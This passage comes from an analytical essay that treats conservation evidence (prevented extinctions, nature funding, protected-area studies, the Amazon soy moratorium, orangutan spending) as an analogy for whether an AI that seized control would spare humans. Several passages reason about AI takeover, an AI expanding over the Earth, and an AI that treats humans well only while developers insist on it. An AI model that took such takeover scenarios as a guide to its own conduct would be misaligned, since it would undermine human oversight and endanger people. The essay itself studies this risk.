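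Assessors also record extinctions late, because they wait until they have good reason to believe that the last individual is dead, which can take decades. They declared the slender-billed curlew extinct in 2025, thirty years after the last confirmed sighting. Some species that died out recently are therefore still listed as critically endangered, and part of the apparent slowdown may disappear as assessors record these extinctions.

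### Extinctions that people prevented

To credit conservation with a species' survival, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without it. Bolam, Mair and colleagues attempted this across birds and mammals in *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?* (2021). They identified species close enough to extinction that they could plausibly have died out without help, and summarized each one's numbers, threats and conservation history. Experts then independently estimated how likely each species was to have gone extinct if conservation had stopped. They read one another's reasoning and revised their estimates, a procedure known as the Delphi method.

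According to the paper, conservation prevented 21–32 bird extinctions and 7–16 mammal extinctions between 1993 and 2020. The lower figures include only the cases where the experts were most confident. Over the same period, 10 bird and 5 mammal species died out or probably did. Without conservation, the total would have been 43–63 species instead of 15, or 2.9–4.2 times as many.

This is the best evidence that weak concern can prevent extinctions, but it rests on expert judgement. No one can observe what would have happened to the same species without conservation, and experts who have spent their careers in the field may overrate what it achieves. The count could also be too low, because it leaves out species that conservation kept from ever getting close to extinction. Many of the rescued species remain in great danger, so some of these extinctions may only have been delayed. Birds and mammals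 also attract far more help than other animals, so the same ratio may not hold for beetles or snails.

Direct comparisons avoid some of these weaknesses. In *The positive impact of conservation action* (2024), Langhammer, Bull and colleagues combined 186 studies containing 665 trials that each compared a conservation measure with doing nothing. In two-thirds of the trials, the measure improved the state of nature or slowed its decline. Mongabay reports that removing invasive species, restoring habitat and managing protected areas worked especially well, with the largest measurable benefits on islands.

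A population can still decline in a trial that counts as a success in this sense. For example, it might fall by 40% where people acted and by 50% where they did not. The two-thirds figure also covers only measures that somebody carried out and evaluated, and people may evaluate and publish their better projects more often. It is good evidence that conservation can work, but it doesn't measure how often people attempt it.

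Some recoveries are large. The Arabian oryx, a desert antelope, died out in the wild in the 1970s after uncontrolled hunting, but zoos and breeding centres kept the species alive. *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery* (Nitnaware, 2026) reports that more than 1,200 mature oryx now live in the wild. It also gives the IUCN's estimate that the number of mature sei whales has tripled since whaling stopped across most of their range, from around 15,000 in the mid-1970s to around 45,000. Even so, there may be 50–70% fewer sei whales than in 1956.

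Both species had declined because people hunted them, so the remedy was mostly to stop hunting. Hunters lose their catch when a hunt ends, but the sea or desert stays as it was and nobody has to give up a farm. These cases show that people will sometimes forgo a resource for an animal's sake. They are weaker evidence that people will refrain from converting habitat, because that would mean leaving valuable land unused indefinitely.

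Recoveries are also the exception. Six times as many species were declining as improving, according to the University of Cambridge's *Conservation efforts are bringing species back from the brink*. It describes a review of more than 67,000 animal species, which found that targeted conservation had helped many of them recover. The Iberian lynx population, for instance, has grown from a few hundred animals to a few thousand.

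### The human weight on other species

Dividing what the world spends on nature by everything it produces gives a rough estimate of how much people care about other species. In *State of Finance for Nature 2026*, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) puts 2023 spending on "nature-based solutions", which means protecting, restoring and better managing ecosystems, at $220 billion. That was roughly 0.2% of that year's world output of about $106 trillion. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, used a narrower definition in *A Comprehensive Overview of Global Biodiversity Finance* (2020) and found spending of $78–91 billion a year for 2015–2017, about 0.1% of output.

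On this measure, people give all other species together a weight of one or two thousandths. Greenblatt thinks an AI would need to give up a billionth of its resources to keep humans alive, which is about a million times less. Even if people divided the $220 billion equally among the 50,633 threatened species, each would still get more than $4 million a year, or about 40 billionths of world output.

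The same reports show far more money going to activities that damage nature. UNEP counts $7.3 trillion in 2023, made up of $4.9 trillion in private finance and $2.4 trillion in environmentally harmful public subsidies. That is about 33 times what it counts as spending to protect nature. The OECD counted only government support that could harm wildlife, which it put at about $500 billion a year, roughly six times its figure for conservation. The 33 to 1 ratio is easy to misread, because much of the $7.3 trillion pays for energy, buildings and food that people badly want, and some of those activities could continue with less damage. It does show how little money goes to deliberate protection compared with the activities that make it necessary.

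Subsidies that pay farmers to expand into wild land are harder to excuse, because ending them could spare some habitat and save taxpayers as a group money. Many survive because the people who receive them would lose a lot and would fight to keep them, while each taxpayer would gain very little from ending them.

### Why spending is a poor measure of concern

Spending depends on prices as well as preferences. Someone who would give $1,000 to save a frog will spend only $10 if $10 is enough, and nothing if the price is $1 million. Low spending can therefore mean that people care little, that protection is cheap, or that it is too expensive to attempt. The weight in the threshold calculation is the most an agent would give up, which may be far more than it spends.

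Spending also understates concern when nobody organizes the people who care, as with the palm oil buyers in the earlier example. Conservation budgets leave out most of what people give up. When governments banned whaling, the main sacrifice was the lost sales of whale products, which do not appear as spending on whales.

Other errors make spending figures overstate concern for animals. People restore mangroves partly to protect their own houses from storms, and governments pay for parks partly to attract tourists. Spending for these reasons doesn't show concern for the animals themselves, and an AI that didn't need storm protection or tourism might have no similar reason to keep a habitat. UNEP's broad definition includes more of this self-interested spending than the OECD's.

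A thousandth is therefore only a rough indication of scale. It doesn't measure how much people would give up if they faced a single, enforceable choice between a species and the land it lives on.

### Which species get the money

Conservation funding is divided very unequally among threatened species. In *Limited and biased global conservation funding means most threatened species remain unsupported* (2025), Guénard, Hughes and colleagues examined about 14,600 conservation projects over 25 years, worth nearly $2 billion. Vertebrates received 83% of the money, and 85% of that went to birds and mammals. Plants and invertebrates each received less than 7% of the total. Amphibians received under 3%, although about two-fifths of their species are threatened. About 29% of the money went to species that the Red List classifies as least concern.

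Researchers also favour some groups of animals over others. *Q&A: Extinctions and the impact of Homo sapiens* (2012) cites a count of 2,700 papers published over 15 years in two leading conservation journals. Of these, 69% were about vertebrates, mostly birds and mammals. Only 11% were about invertebrates, and a third of those dealt with butterflies and moths. Known invertebrate species outnumber vertebrates many times over.

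Money spent on a popular species can also help others that share its habitat. A tiger reserve protects the beetles inside it, so the funding figures somewhat overstate how neglected those beetles are. But a beetle species found only outside tiger reserves gets no such benefit.

An average weight is therefore a poor guide to how any one species will fare. People's concern for "nature" can be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year while a particular river snail gets none of it. Similarly, if an AI cared a little about living things in general, whether it protected humans would depend on how highly it ranked them among species, just as people rank pandas above river snails.

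### Does weak concern save species but not numbers?

The evidence partly fits the view that weak concern often prevents a species' extinction but seldom prevents a large decline. Bolam and colleagues found that people had saved about two to three times as many bird and mammal species from extinction since 1993 as had been lost. Over much the same period, North America kept losing birds, and the share of the world's bird species in decline rose to more than half.

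There are good reasons to expect this. The last few hundred animals need little land, and a zoo can sometimes hold them. People also tend to care more about a species as it becomes rarer. Like the logarithmic agent in the earlier model, they care much more about the thousandth oryx than they would about the millionth. Laws and donors often respond when a species is listed as threatened, which may happen only after most of the damage is done.

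The pattern has exceptions in both directions. The green sea turtle was saved from extinction and also recovered in numbers, moving from endangered to least concern after decades of work to protect its nests and keep it out of fishing nets. Many snail species went extinct without anyone trying to save them. Weak concern seems to protect animals best when people like them and can help them without giving up much land.

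Large declines that people prevented are also much harder to see than extinctions they prevented. A monkey species that a park has kept common for fifty years is on no list of rescued species. Researchers have not counted such cases worldwide, so "seldom" is a reasonable guess that may be too pessimistic.

Most species have survived without anyone's help. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, counted 102 genera (groups of closely related species) that had died out in 500 years. That is under 0.5% of the genera they examined, according to Science News' *A sixth mass extinction?*. Organized conservation hardly existed for most of that time. The other genera survived mainly because people had not yet found a use for every place they lived, and because a species can persist for a long time on a small part of its old range.

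This weakens the argument that because monkeys have survived under humans, humans would probably survive under AI. Some monkeys have survived because people cared about them, but many have survived because of steep hillsides, poor soils and the limits of human industry. An AI that kept expanding until it had a use for almost all of the Earth's surface would leave few such places, and people would then depend on its concern more than most wild species have ever depended on ours.

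## Evaluations of protected areas, moratoria and certification

Some parks include land that people have found no use for, so standing forest there does not by itself show that the park protected it.

### Comparing like with like

Between 2000 and 2004, people cleared about half a percent of the forest inside protected areas in the Brazilian Amazon and more than 5% of the forest outside them, according to *Protected Areas’ Impacts on Brazilian Amazon Deforestation*. This gap alone doesn't show how much clearing protection prevented, because the protected land differed from the rest, and people clear less forest anyway where roads and cities are far away, slopes are steep or soil is poor.

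Researchers usually correct for this by matching. They pair each protected plot with an unprotected one that has a similar slope, soil and distance from roads, and compare what happened to the two. Suppose a park and the land around it look like this:

| Type of land | Share of the park | Share of the land outside | Cleared in the park | Cleared outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 80% | 20% | 1% | 2% |
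| Flat | 20% | 80% | 10% | 20% |

Overall, people cleared 2.8% of the park (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%). They would have cleared 5.6% of unprotected land with the same mix of slopes (0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20%), so the park cut clearing by half. A simple comparison with the land outside, where people cleared 16.4%, would overstate the reduction as 83%.

Matching can allow only for differences that somebody has measured. If a government puts its parks where villagers already guard the forest, and no data set records the guarding, matching will credit the parks with the villagers' work. A before-and-after comparison with a control group removes some of these hidden differences. Suppose clearing falls from 4% to 1% a year after a government creates a park, while on similar unprotected land it falls from 4% to 3% because the price of beef has dropped. The park's effect is then

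(1 − 4) − (3 − 4) = −2

percentage points a year, rather than −3. This method assumes that both areas would have followed the same trend without the park. Researchers can check whether the trends were similar in earlier years, but not whether they would have stayed similar.

### Reserves on land few people wanted

Conservationists have long complained that governments protect "rock and ice". *High and Far* (Joppa and Pfaff 2009) tested this in 147 countries by estimating which features of a square kilometre predicted that it would be in a reserve. Slope was a significant predictor in 132 countries, and in 107 of them reserves tended to be on steeper land. Reserves also tended to be farther from roads in 108 countries and closer in 26, and farther from cities in 107 and closer in 33. The evidence that reserves are on poor farmland is weaker. They tended to be on worse farmland in 76 countries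 and on better farmland in 56, a difference that could be due to chance.

The strictest reserves were steeper and more remote than the others. Joppa and Pfaff suggest that governments may find it easier, financially and politically, to protect land of little value. There are exceptions, such as US national wildlife refuges, which tend to be on low-lying, productive land because they are meant for breeding birds.

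*Global protected area impacts* (Joppa and Pfaff, 2010) used matching to estimate how much protection had slowed the conversion of natural land. According to a summary in *Forest Loss in Protected Areas and Intact Forest Landscapes*, matching reduced the estimated effect in 80% of the countries studied, but protection still slowed conversion in 75% of the countries studied.

In *A forest loss report card for the world's protected areas*, Wolf, Levi and colleagues (2021) compared more than 18,000 protected areas with similar unprotected land and found that protection had reduced the rate of deforestation by 41%. Protected areas contained about 15.7% of the world's forest, but they estimated that this was equivalent to fully protecting only 6.5% of the world's forest.

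Protecting a habitat does not always help the animals in it. *Protected areas have a mixed impact on waterbirds, but management helps* (Wauchope, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared 27,055 waterbird populations at 1,506 protected areas before and after protection, and against a control group. Some populations did better after protection and others did worse, and those in areas managed for waterbirds were more likely to benefit. Simpler methods that left out either the control group or the years before protection gave the wrong answer for 37–50% of the populations.

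How much a reserve achieves depends partly on what the land is worth. In Costa Rica, parks prevented more clearing when they were near the capital, near main roads and on gentle slopes, according to research summarized by Duke University (2009). But *Making parks make a difference* points out that strict protection of economically valuable land may only partly remove the incentive to exploit it, and could even achieve less than milder rules or a park in a less threatened place.

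We would expect both findings if concern is weak. Suppose the public would give up $500 a hectare to keep each of three forests, which would be worth nothing, $100 and $10,000 a hectare to a farmer. The first survives whether or not anyone cares about it, the second survives because the public cares, and the third is cleared anyway. An evaluator who looked only at remote mountain parks, which resemble the first forest, or only at prime farmland, which resembles the third, could therefore conclude that concern achieves almost nothing.

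If an AI could use every part of the Earth's surface, and Greenblatt's estimate of what sparing humans would take is right, humans would be in the position of the second forest rather than the first, and even slight concern could decide whether they lived. Parks on unwanted land are weak evidence about that case, because creating them required little sacrifice and brought little benefit.

### Damage that moves elsewhere

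Leakage can be local, as when a farmer who cannot expand into a new park clears the land next to it instead. It can also occur through prices. If less land is available for cattle, beef becomes slightly more expensive, which gives ranchers in another country more reason to clear forest.

Leakage can mislead evaluators as well as reduce the benefit. Suppose people would have cleared 10 hectares in each of two similar forests. A park then stops all clearing in the first, but half of that clearing moves to the second, raising the total there to 15 hectares. An evaluator who uses the second forest as the comparison will conclude that the park saved 15 hectares. It actually saved 10 inside its borders and 5 overall.

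The outcome also depends on which species live in each place. In *Time to fix the biodiversity leak*, Balmford, Ball and colleagues (2025) estimated what would happen if people returned farmland to nature and other countries made up the lost production. For soy farms in Brazil, the gain to wildlife was about five times the damage elsewhere. Restoring cropland in Britain did about five times as much damage elsewhere as good locally, because some of the replacement food would come from places with more vulnerable species. These examples show that a sincere attempt to help wildlife can do net harm, though they are modelled and the results depend on assumptions about where production would move.

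A single AI in control of everything would have no rivals to clear land in its place, but it could cause leakage by itself. If it needed a fixed amount of energy and spared one inhabited region, it would build more power plants somewhere else. People there would be worse off unless the AI's concern covered them too.

### How the Amazon soy moratorium worked

The Amazon soy moratorium was a voluntary pact among traders who bought soy from Brazilian farmers. In May 2006, the environmental group Greenpeace published a report linking three American traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to millions of hectares of deforestation in the Amazon. Rajão, Valdiones and colleagues (2026) recount in *End of the Soy Moratorium puts 13 million hectares in the Amazon* that Greenpeace's campaign nearly led major buyers, especially in Europe, to boycott Amazon soy. By July, two trade associations that handled 90%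 of the region's soy had announced a two-year ban on buying soy from newly cleared land. The members kept renewing the ban and made it indefinite in 2016. The later version excluded soy grown on any land cleared after July 2008, even where Brazilian law allowed the clearing.

Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, describe how the pact worked. A group of traders, environmental organizations and government agencies commissioned a map of soy fields every year. In districts with a sizeable amount of soy, the group checked new fields against the government's satellite record of deforestation. It used a public register of rural properties and field visits to identify farms that had broken the rule. Traders had to consult the list of these farms before buying.

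The pact solved much of the problem that the palm oil buyers faced in the earlier example. A single trader who refused soy from new clearings would have lost it to a competitor, but when almost all the traders refused together, many farmers had nowhere else to sell. The pact also affected ranchers and speculators who had never grown soy. If they cleared forest after 2008, they could not later sell the land at a good price to a farmer who supplied the members.

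To measure the effect, Heilmayr and colleagues used two limits on the pact's reach. It covered the Amazon but not the Cerrado, the savanna region next to it, and it mattered mainly on land suitable for soy. They therefore compared how clearing changed after 2006 on four kinds of land:

effect = (Amazon suitable − Amazon unsuitable) − (Cerrado suitable − Cerrado unsuitable),

where each term is the change in the share of forest that people cleared each year. Comparing suitable with unsuitable land in the Amazon removes the influence of policies that affected the whole region. Subtracting the same comparison for the Cerrado removes the influence of soy prices and anything else that affected soy land in both regions.

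In the Amazon, the annual clearing rate fell by 0.98 percentage points more on soy-suitable land than on unsuitable land, compared with 0.42 points more in the Cerrado. Subtracting one from the other gives a reduction of about 0.56 points. Heilmayr and colleagues' full model, fitted to 279,360 forest locations, gives 0.66 points, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.32. They estimated that the pact had reduced deforestation on soy-suitable Amazon land by 35% and had saved 1.8 million hectares of forest in ten years, plus or minus 0.9 million.

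Clearing on soy-suitable Amazon land fell by about two-thirds, from 3.2% a year before the moratorium to 1.1% in its first decade. Heilmayr and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of the decline between 2002 and 2016 to the moratorium. Much of the rest came from government policies, including new reserves and tougher enforcement. DW, the German broadcaster, reports a larger estimate of the moratorium's effect, a fall in deforestation of around 70% in the monitored areas.

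The pact reduced clearing by about 1.5 percentage points a year where the group monitored soy fields and farms were on the property register. It had no detectable effect where neither condition held, and the register had no detectable effect without the pact. Traders needed to know which farm had cleared which forest, and farmers needed to expect to lose sales if they cleared forest.

Heilmayr and colleagues also found no significant increase in leakage into the nearby Cerrado, into unmonitored parts of the Amazon, or from soy to other uses on the same farms, though they could not rule out leakage to more distant places. In *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*, Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026) report that later research has found evidence that some of the pressure did move to regions such as the Cerrado. They still think the pact was the most effective voluntary supply-chain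 policy ever.

### What the soy industry gave up

The moratorium succeeded partly because farmers could expand without clearing much forest. When it began, people had already cleared between 9.7 and 15 million hectares of Amazon land suitable for soy. Farmers planted on old pasture, and the region's soy area more than tripled with little direct clearing of forest.

Rausch and colleagues estimate that soy farmers could have expanded onto another 1.7 million hectares of their own land, almost 20% of the area they planted in 2024, without violating the moratorium. Only about 60,000 hectares of forest on soy farms could still be legally cleared. Farmers in areas under the moratorium received prices no lower, on average, than those in comparable areas nearby. WWF-Switzerland funded this research, and WWF-Brazil and Greenpeace Brazil defended the moratorium in court, so the findings come from people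 with a stake in the dispute. But the large supply of cleared land is well documented, and farmers' rapid expansion during the moratorium is hard to explain if it heavily burdened all of them.

An average can hide large losses for some people. Brazilian law requires landowners in the Amazon to keep 80% of their land as forest and lets them clear the rest. The moratorium removed much of the value of clearing that 20%, and landowners at the edge of the forest who had counted on it received no compensation. Rausch and colleagues suspect that hopes of profiting from expanding the frontier drove much of the opposition to the moratorium.

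The moratorium is therefore good evidence that weak concern can save habitat when a substitute is available. But it provides little evidence of how traders would have chosen between the forest and further growth if farmers had run out of old pasture to use instead.

### How the moratorium collapsed

Soy producers had complained for years that the pact was stricter than the law. Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy-producing state, and other states eventually passed laws withdrawing tax breaks from companies whose environmental standards went beyond legal requirements. *Sustainable soy* (Chandrasekhar, 2026) reports that the traders also came under investigation as a possible cartel because they had acted together. In September 2025, Brazil's antitrust agency ordered the pact suspended from 1 January 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *Amazon Soy Moratorium*.

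In January 2026 Abiove, the association that represents Cargill, Bunge, ADM and other large traders, announced that it was leaving the soy moratorium. Mongabay's *End of Brazil’s soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026) reports that Amaggi and Glencore, two traders outside the association, also left. Individual companies could have stayed by giving up their tax breaks in Mato Grosso. By July, the moratorium's website no longer listed any members.

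On 12 August 2026, Brazil's Supreme Court ruled that companies are free to make a pact like the soy moratorium, but that states do not have to grant benefits to those that do (Macia, 2026, *STF valida moratória da soja, mas mantém restrições com “ideia de equilíbrio”*). The ruling also ended the related cases in the courts and at the antitrust agency (O Tempo, 2026, *STF extingue todos os processos sobre Moratória da Soja na Justiça*). This removed a legal obstacle, but companies that join such a pact can still lose state benefits. Abiove welcomed the decision but spoke of the moratorium in the past tense, and Mato Grosso's soy producers promised to fight any successor (Sá Pessoa, 2026, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy*).

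The traders may have cared as much about the forest in 2026 as they had ten years earlier, but their opponents had deliberately made protecting it more expensive. In the threshold model, the cost of sparing rose while the weight stayed the same. The model treats that cost as a fact about land and resources, but other parties can add to it. An AI that wanted to spare humans could face similar pressure if more powerful AIs objected and could punish it.

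The traders joined after a campaign threatened their sales and reputations, so they were responding at least partly to other people's concern for the forest. That kind of commitment lasts only as long as the pressure does. Similarly, an AI that treated humans well because its developers insisted on it would lose its reason to do so after a takeover.

Rausch and colleagues forecast that the end of the pact will lead to an extra 1.4 million hectares (± 0.67 million) of deforestation over ten years, about 17% of the area cleared across the Brazilian Amazon in the past decade. They based the forecast on the effect measured in 2006–2016, so it could be too low if the growing biofuel industry increases demand for land, or too high if the government enforces its laws better than it did then. Much larger numbers in the news, such as the 13 million hectares in the brief by Rajão and colleagues, are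 estimates of the forest at risk rather than the expected loss.

Companies could still make separate promises, but Rausch and colleagues doubt that these would work as well. If half of buyers refuse soy from new clearings, farmers can sell that soy to the other half, while the committed buyers take soy from old fields. Every committed buyer can then truthfully advertise deforestation-free soy even though total clearing has hardly changed. In the Cerrado, companies with such commitments handled less than half of soy exports at the time of Heilmayr's study.

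### Protection that governments withdraw

Parks have a firmer legal basis than a traders' pact, but governments can shrink or abolish them too. *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters* (Golden Kroner, Qin and colleagues, 2019) documents 3,749 cases between 1892 and 2018 in which governments weakened a protected area's rules, shrank the area or removed its protection. These changes took about 52 million hectares out of protection, an area slightly larger than Spain, and loosened the rules on another 166 million. Most cases had occurred since 2000, and about 62% were linked to industrial projects such as mines, dams and oil wells.

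The count shows that legal protection is least reliable when someone finds a valuable use for the land. It does not measure how much habitat people later destroyed, because a government may abolish a park that nobody then develops, or may have let loggers into a park long before changing the law. Some of the changes returned land to communities that had lost it when the park was created.

A change of government can weaken protection without changing a protected area's boundaries. Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon fell by 84% between 2004 and 2012, then doubled by 2019 while the soy moratorium was in force. Heilmayr and colleagues argue that it helps to have both public laws and private agreements because one may hold when the other fails. In the Amazon, though, state governments used their tax laws to undo the private agreement, so the two were less independent than they seemed.

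People may also clear forest because they expect a rule to change. Some in the soy industry have proposed moving the moratorium's cutoff date from 2008 to 2020. Rausch and colleagues object that this would pardon everyone who cleared land between those dates and encourage others to clear now and wait for the next pardon.

### Palm oil certification and the EU regulation

Certification lets buyers pay for products from farms that meet a standard. The main scheme for palm oil is the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), run by growers, traders, manufacturers and environmental groups. In *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia*, Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues (2018) compared certified and uncertified plantations from 2001 to 2015. They estimated that certification had reduced deforestation by a third, from 9.8% of the remaining forest a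 year to 6.6%. They found no effect on fires or on the clearing of peatland forest.

The reduction saved little forest because most plantations had already lost nearly all of theirs by the time they were certified. In 2015, certified plantations held less than 1% of the forest that remained on Indonesian oil palm plantations. The companies that could most easily get certified joined first, much as governments put parks on land that few people wanted.

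In a second, less favourable evaluation, Morgans and colleagues (2018) compared certified and uncertified plantations in Indonesian Borneo on environmental, social and economic measures, and found no significant difference in any of them. Both evaluations concern plantations certified before the RSPO adopted stricter rules against clearing forest in late 2018, so they may understate what certification achieves now.

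The European Union's compulsory deforestation regulation, adopted in 2023, bans the sale of beef, soy, palm oil, wood, cocoa, coffee and rubber from land deforested after 2020. Companies have to record where the goods were produced, and competitors inside the EU cannot gain an advantage by ignoring the rule. But producers can still send goods from newly cleared land to other countries and supply Europe from older fields.

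The regulation also shows how a commitment can weaken before it takes effect. The EU first planned to apply it from the end of 2024, then postponed it by a year. In December 2025 the EU delayed it again, to 30 December 2026 for large and medium companies and to mid-2027 for most smaller ones. Rausch and colleagues described it in July 2026 as "weakened and delayed". Researchers therefore cannot yet measure the effects of applying it, although some companies have already changed how they trace their supplies in preparation.

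Importers can also apply pressure mainly for reasons other than protecting forests. In June 2026, the US trade representative cited Mato Grosso's law as one reason for a 25% tariff on Brazil, arguing that the law gave Brazilian producers an unfair advantage by discouraging voluntary protection. If the tariff leads Brazil to restore some of that protection, the forest may have benefited more from concern for American farmers than from concern for the forest's animals.

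### Land held by the people who live on it

Wild animals cannot own their habitat, but Indigenous peoples hold legal rights to large areas of tropical forest. In *Reduced deforestation and degradation in Indigenous Lands pan-tropically*, Sze, Carrasco and colleagues (2022) matched Indigenous lands with comparable unprotected land and found about a fifth less deforestation on the Indigenous lands.

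The difference could come from how Indigenous communities use the forest, from their legal power to keep others out, or from both. In *Collective property rights reduce deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon*, Baragwanath and Bayi (2020) compared forest just inside the borders of Indigenous territories with forest just outside. Deforestation was lower inside territories where the government had granted full property rights. They found no such effect in territories still waiting for those rights, although Indigenous people lived there too. This suggests that legal title accounted for much of the difference.

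Land rights protect the owners' choices, and owners may choose to farm. The Paresi people of Mato Grosso already grow soy on about 3% of their 564,000-hectare territory, and may grow more now that the moratorium has ended. That expansion would count as a loss in a study of forest cover, but the people who depend on the land would have chosen it.

Of these cases, Indigenous land most resembles the situation of humans facing a powerful AI, because the people who need the land can speak, organize and go to court. Yet they still rely on a government stronger than they are. In Brazil, agricultural lobbies are pushing for a constitutional amendment to override Supreme Court decisions that defend Indigenous claims to ancestral land. After an AI takeover, land titles would protect people only if the AIs chose to respect those titles.

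## Case histories: orangutans and mountain gorillas

Orangutans have national parks, ranger patrols, certified plantations and generous supporters abroad, yet their numbers keep falling. Mountain gorillas are far rarer, but their numbers have been rising since the 1980s. People care about both apes, so something else must explain much of the difference.

### What a billion dollars bought

Santika, Sherman and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of 20 years of conservation investments in protecting orangutans*, added up 259 investments by governments, charities, companies and research centres between 2000 and 2019. These totalled $870 million, or $1.16 billion after adjusting for inflation. The money went to Sumatra, Kalimantan (Indonesian Borneo) and Sabah (a Malaysian state in northern Borneo). Many organizations publish no detailed accounts, so the team filled the gaps with figures from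 similar organizations nearby.

The team then estimated what would have happened without this work. They divided the orangutans' range into squares five kilometres across, and the twenty years into four periods. They used nest counts, sightings and interviews with villagers to identify where orangutans were living in each period, then fitted a statistical model of how the chance of finding orangutans in a square varied with forest cover, rainfall, distance from oil palm plantations and distance from each type of conservation work. To simulate the absence of patrols, they multiplied every square's distance from the nearest patrol by 100 and ran the model again. They did the same for parks, and also assumed that without them people would have cleared the forest inside their boundaries about twice as fast in Borneo and four times as fast in Sumatra.

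Suppose the model gives a square a 60% chance of containing orangutans in the first period and a 48% chance in the last, with rangers patrolling nearby. Without the patrols, it gives 40% for the last period. The patrols therefore improve the chance by a fifth (from 40% to 48%), even though it has fallen by a fifth since the first period (from 60% to 48%). If the patrols cost $20,000 a year, that is a 10% improvement for every $10,000.

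The real results followed this pattern. Conservation helped, but the average probability of finding orangutans still fell by roughly 20% between the first period and the last. The team converted the probabilities into numbers of animals:

| Region | Yearly spending per km² | Orangutans per 25 km², 2000–2004 | Orangutans per 25 km², 2015–2019 | Best return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabah | $676 | 13.9 | 11.4 | Public outreach |
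| Sumatra | $272 | 10.3 | 8.7 | Patrols |
| Kalimantan | $85 | 17.4 | 13.8 | Protecting habitat |

Across the three regions, protecting habitat gave the best return, a 12% improvement per square for every $10,000 a year, followed by patrols at 9.2%. In Sumatra, protecting forest achieved more than patrolling it, but land was so expensive that patrols gave better value.

Moving orangutans out of danger and releasing them elsewhere was the most expensive conservation activity per square kilometre in Kalimantan. It did little for the wild population but remains popular with donors. Hemanath Swarna, an ecological economist who was not involved in the research, told Mongabay that people may give money to relieve an injured animal's suffering without helping its population to survive. Such donors care about orangutans, but their concern does not preserve the forest.

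These estimates are rough. The model treats a large patrol and a small one as equally useful if they are equally far away. It also assumes that clearing would have been four times as fast without the Sumatran parks, which is doubtful. Santika and colleagues write that the parks reduced clearing "by a quarter", which implies it would have been about 1.3 times as fast without them. If they meant "to a quarter", the assumption is consistent with their finding, but otherwise the model overstates how much those parks helped.

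Erik Meijaard, one of the researchers, told Mongabay that 100,000 orangutans had disappeared despite the spending, and that the loss would probably have been 135,000 without it. On those figures, conservationists spent about $33,000 for each orangutan they saved. A loss of 100,000 seems far too large for a 20% decline, because a 20% decline of that size would leave 400,000 orangutans alive, several times the usual estimates. The 20% probably covers only the range where orangutans still live, so any place where clearing wiped them out would drop out of the average.

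### Outbidding oil palm

Conservation spending looks very small compared with the profit from oil palm. *Identifying Where REDD+ Financially Out-Competes Oil Palm in Floodplain Landscapes* (Abram, MacMillan and colleagues, 2016) examined the floodplain of the Kinabatangan river in Sabah, where about 800 orangutans lived. On good land there, oil palm was worth $413–637 per hectare a year, averaged over 25 years.

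At $676 per square kilometre, conservationists were spending $16,900 a year on each 25-square-kilometre square in Sabah. If a whole square were good oil palm land, planters could earn between $1.03 million and $1.59 million a year from its 2,500 hectares, or 61–94 times as much. With 11.4 orangutans in the square, matching the planters' profit would take about $90,000–140,000 a year for each orangutan, compared with the roughly $1,500 conservationists were spending.

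The gap is wider in the other two regions. For peat forest on the Sumatran coast, UN News' *Indonesia’s finances, water supplies and apes set to benefit* (2011) reports a UN estimate of less than $7,400 a hectare once cleared for oil palm. According to GRID-Arendal (2011), which produced graphics for the UN report, the land values are totals for 25 years of profit, discounted at 6.5% a year. The equivalent yearly profit is

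7,400 × 0.065 / (1 − 1.065⁻²⁵) ≈ $607

a hectare at most, or about 220 times what conservationists spent in Sumatra. In Central Kalimantan, Climate Policy Initiative's *Opportunities for Increasing Productivity and Profitability of Oil Palm Smallholder Farmers* (2015) put farmers' profits at 3.7–15.7 million rupiah per hectare a year. That was roughly $280–1,170 at the time, and at least 300 times the spending in Kalimantan. These figures come from different years and methods, but no reasonable correction would close gaps this large.

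Humanity could afford to outbid the planters. The regional spending figures imply about 360,000 square kilometres of orangutan habitat. If all of it could earn as much as the best land in Sabah, matching the profit would cost about $23 billion a year, or 0.02% of world output. This is a high estimate, because much of the forest is too steep or wet for oil palm. Actual spending averaged $58 million a year, about 400 times less and under a millionth of world output. A weight of one millionth would be ample for humans if Greenblatt's estimate is right, but it is far less than orangutans would need on land that planters want.

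A forest can sometimes be protected without anyone matching the profit planters would make from it. Sabah's government increased its protected areas from 12% to nearly 30% of the state, mostly by changing the legal status of land rather than buying it. By 2020, more than 70% of Sabah's orangutans lived inside protected areas. The $676 figure does not include any profit the state gave up by not developing that land.

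Some forest is also much cheaper to save than average. Abram and colleagues examined 30,173 hectares of unprotected forest on the floodplain and found that at least 54% was unsuitable for oil palm because it floods too often. They estimated that carbon credits sold at $3 a tonne could pay more than oil palm on 55% of the forest, for a total of $27 million over 25 years, about what conservationists spent on orangutans in Sabah in a single year. Even at $30 a tonne, credits would pay more on only 69–74% of the forest, and the total would rise to around $400 million. Landowners already held titles that allowed them to convert 64% of the forest to oil palm.

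Planters in the region had also put palms on 15,810 hectares that could support at most a quarter of a normal crop, where they could expect to lose money. They would have been better off leaving that forest standing. Like escaped fires, misjudgments about land can destroy habitat even when sparing it would cost nothing.

Better farming could let oil palm growers produce more oil without clearing more forest. *Improving yield and profit in smallholder oil palm fields through better agronomy* (Sugianto, Donough and colleagues, 2025) reports trials on 30 pairs of fields in Indonesia, where better harvesting, weeding and fertilizing raised yields by about 40% and profits by 20%, with no extra labour. But higher profits per hectare also give growers more reason to plant more land, so higher yields protect forest reliably only if something else stops the clearing. Mixing trees with crops doesn't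 remove the conflict between profit and wildlife either. *Trade-offs between multifunctionality and profit in tropical smallholder landscapes* reports that intensive single-crop farming on Sumatra was always more profitable, at the expense of wildlife.

### Sumatran orangutans since 2011

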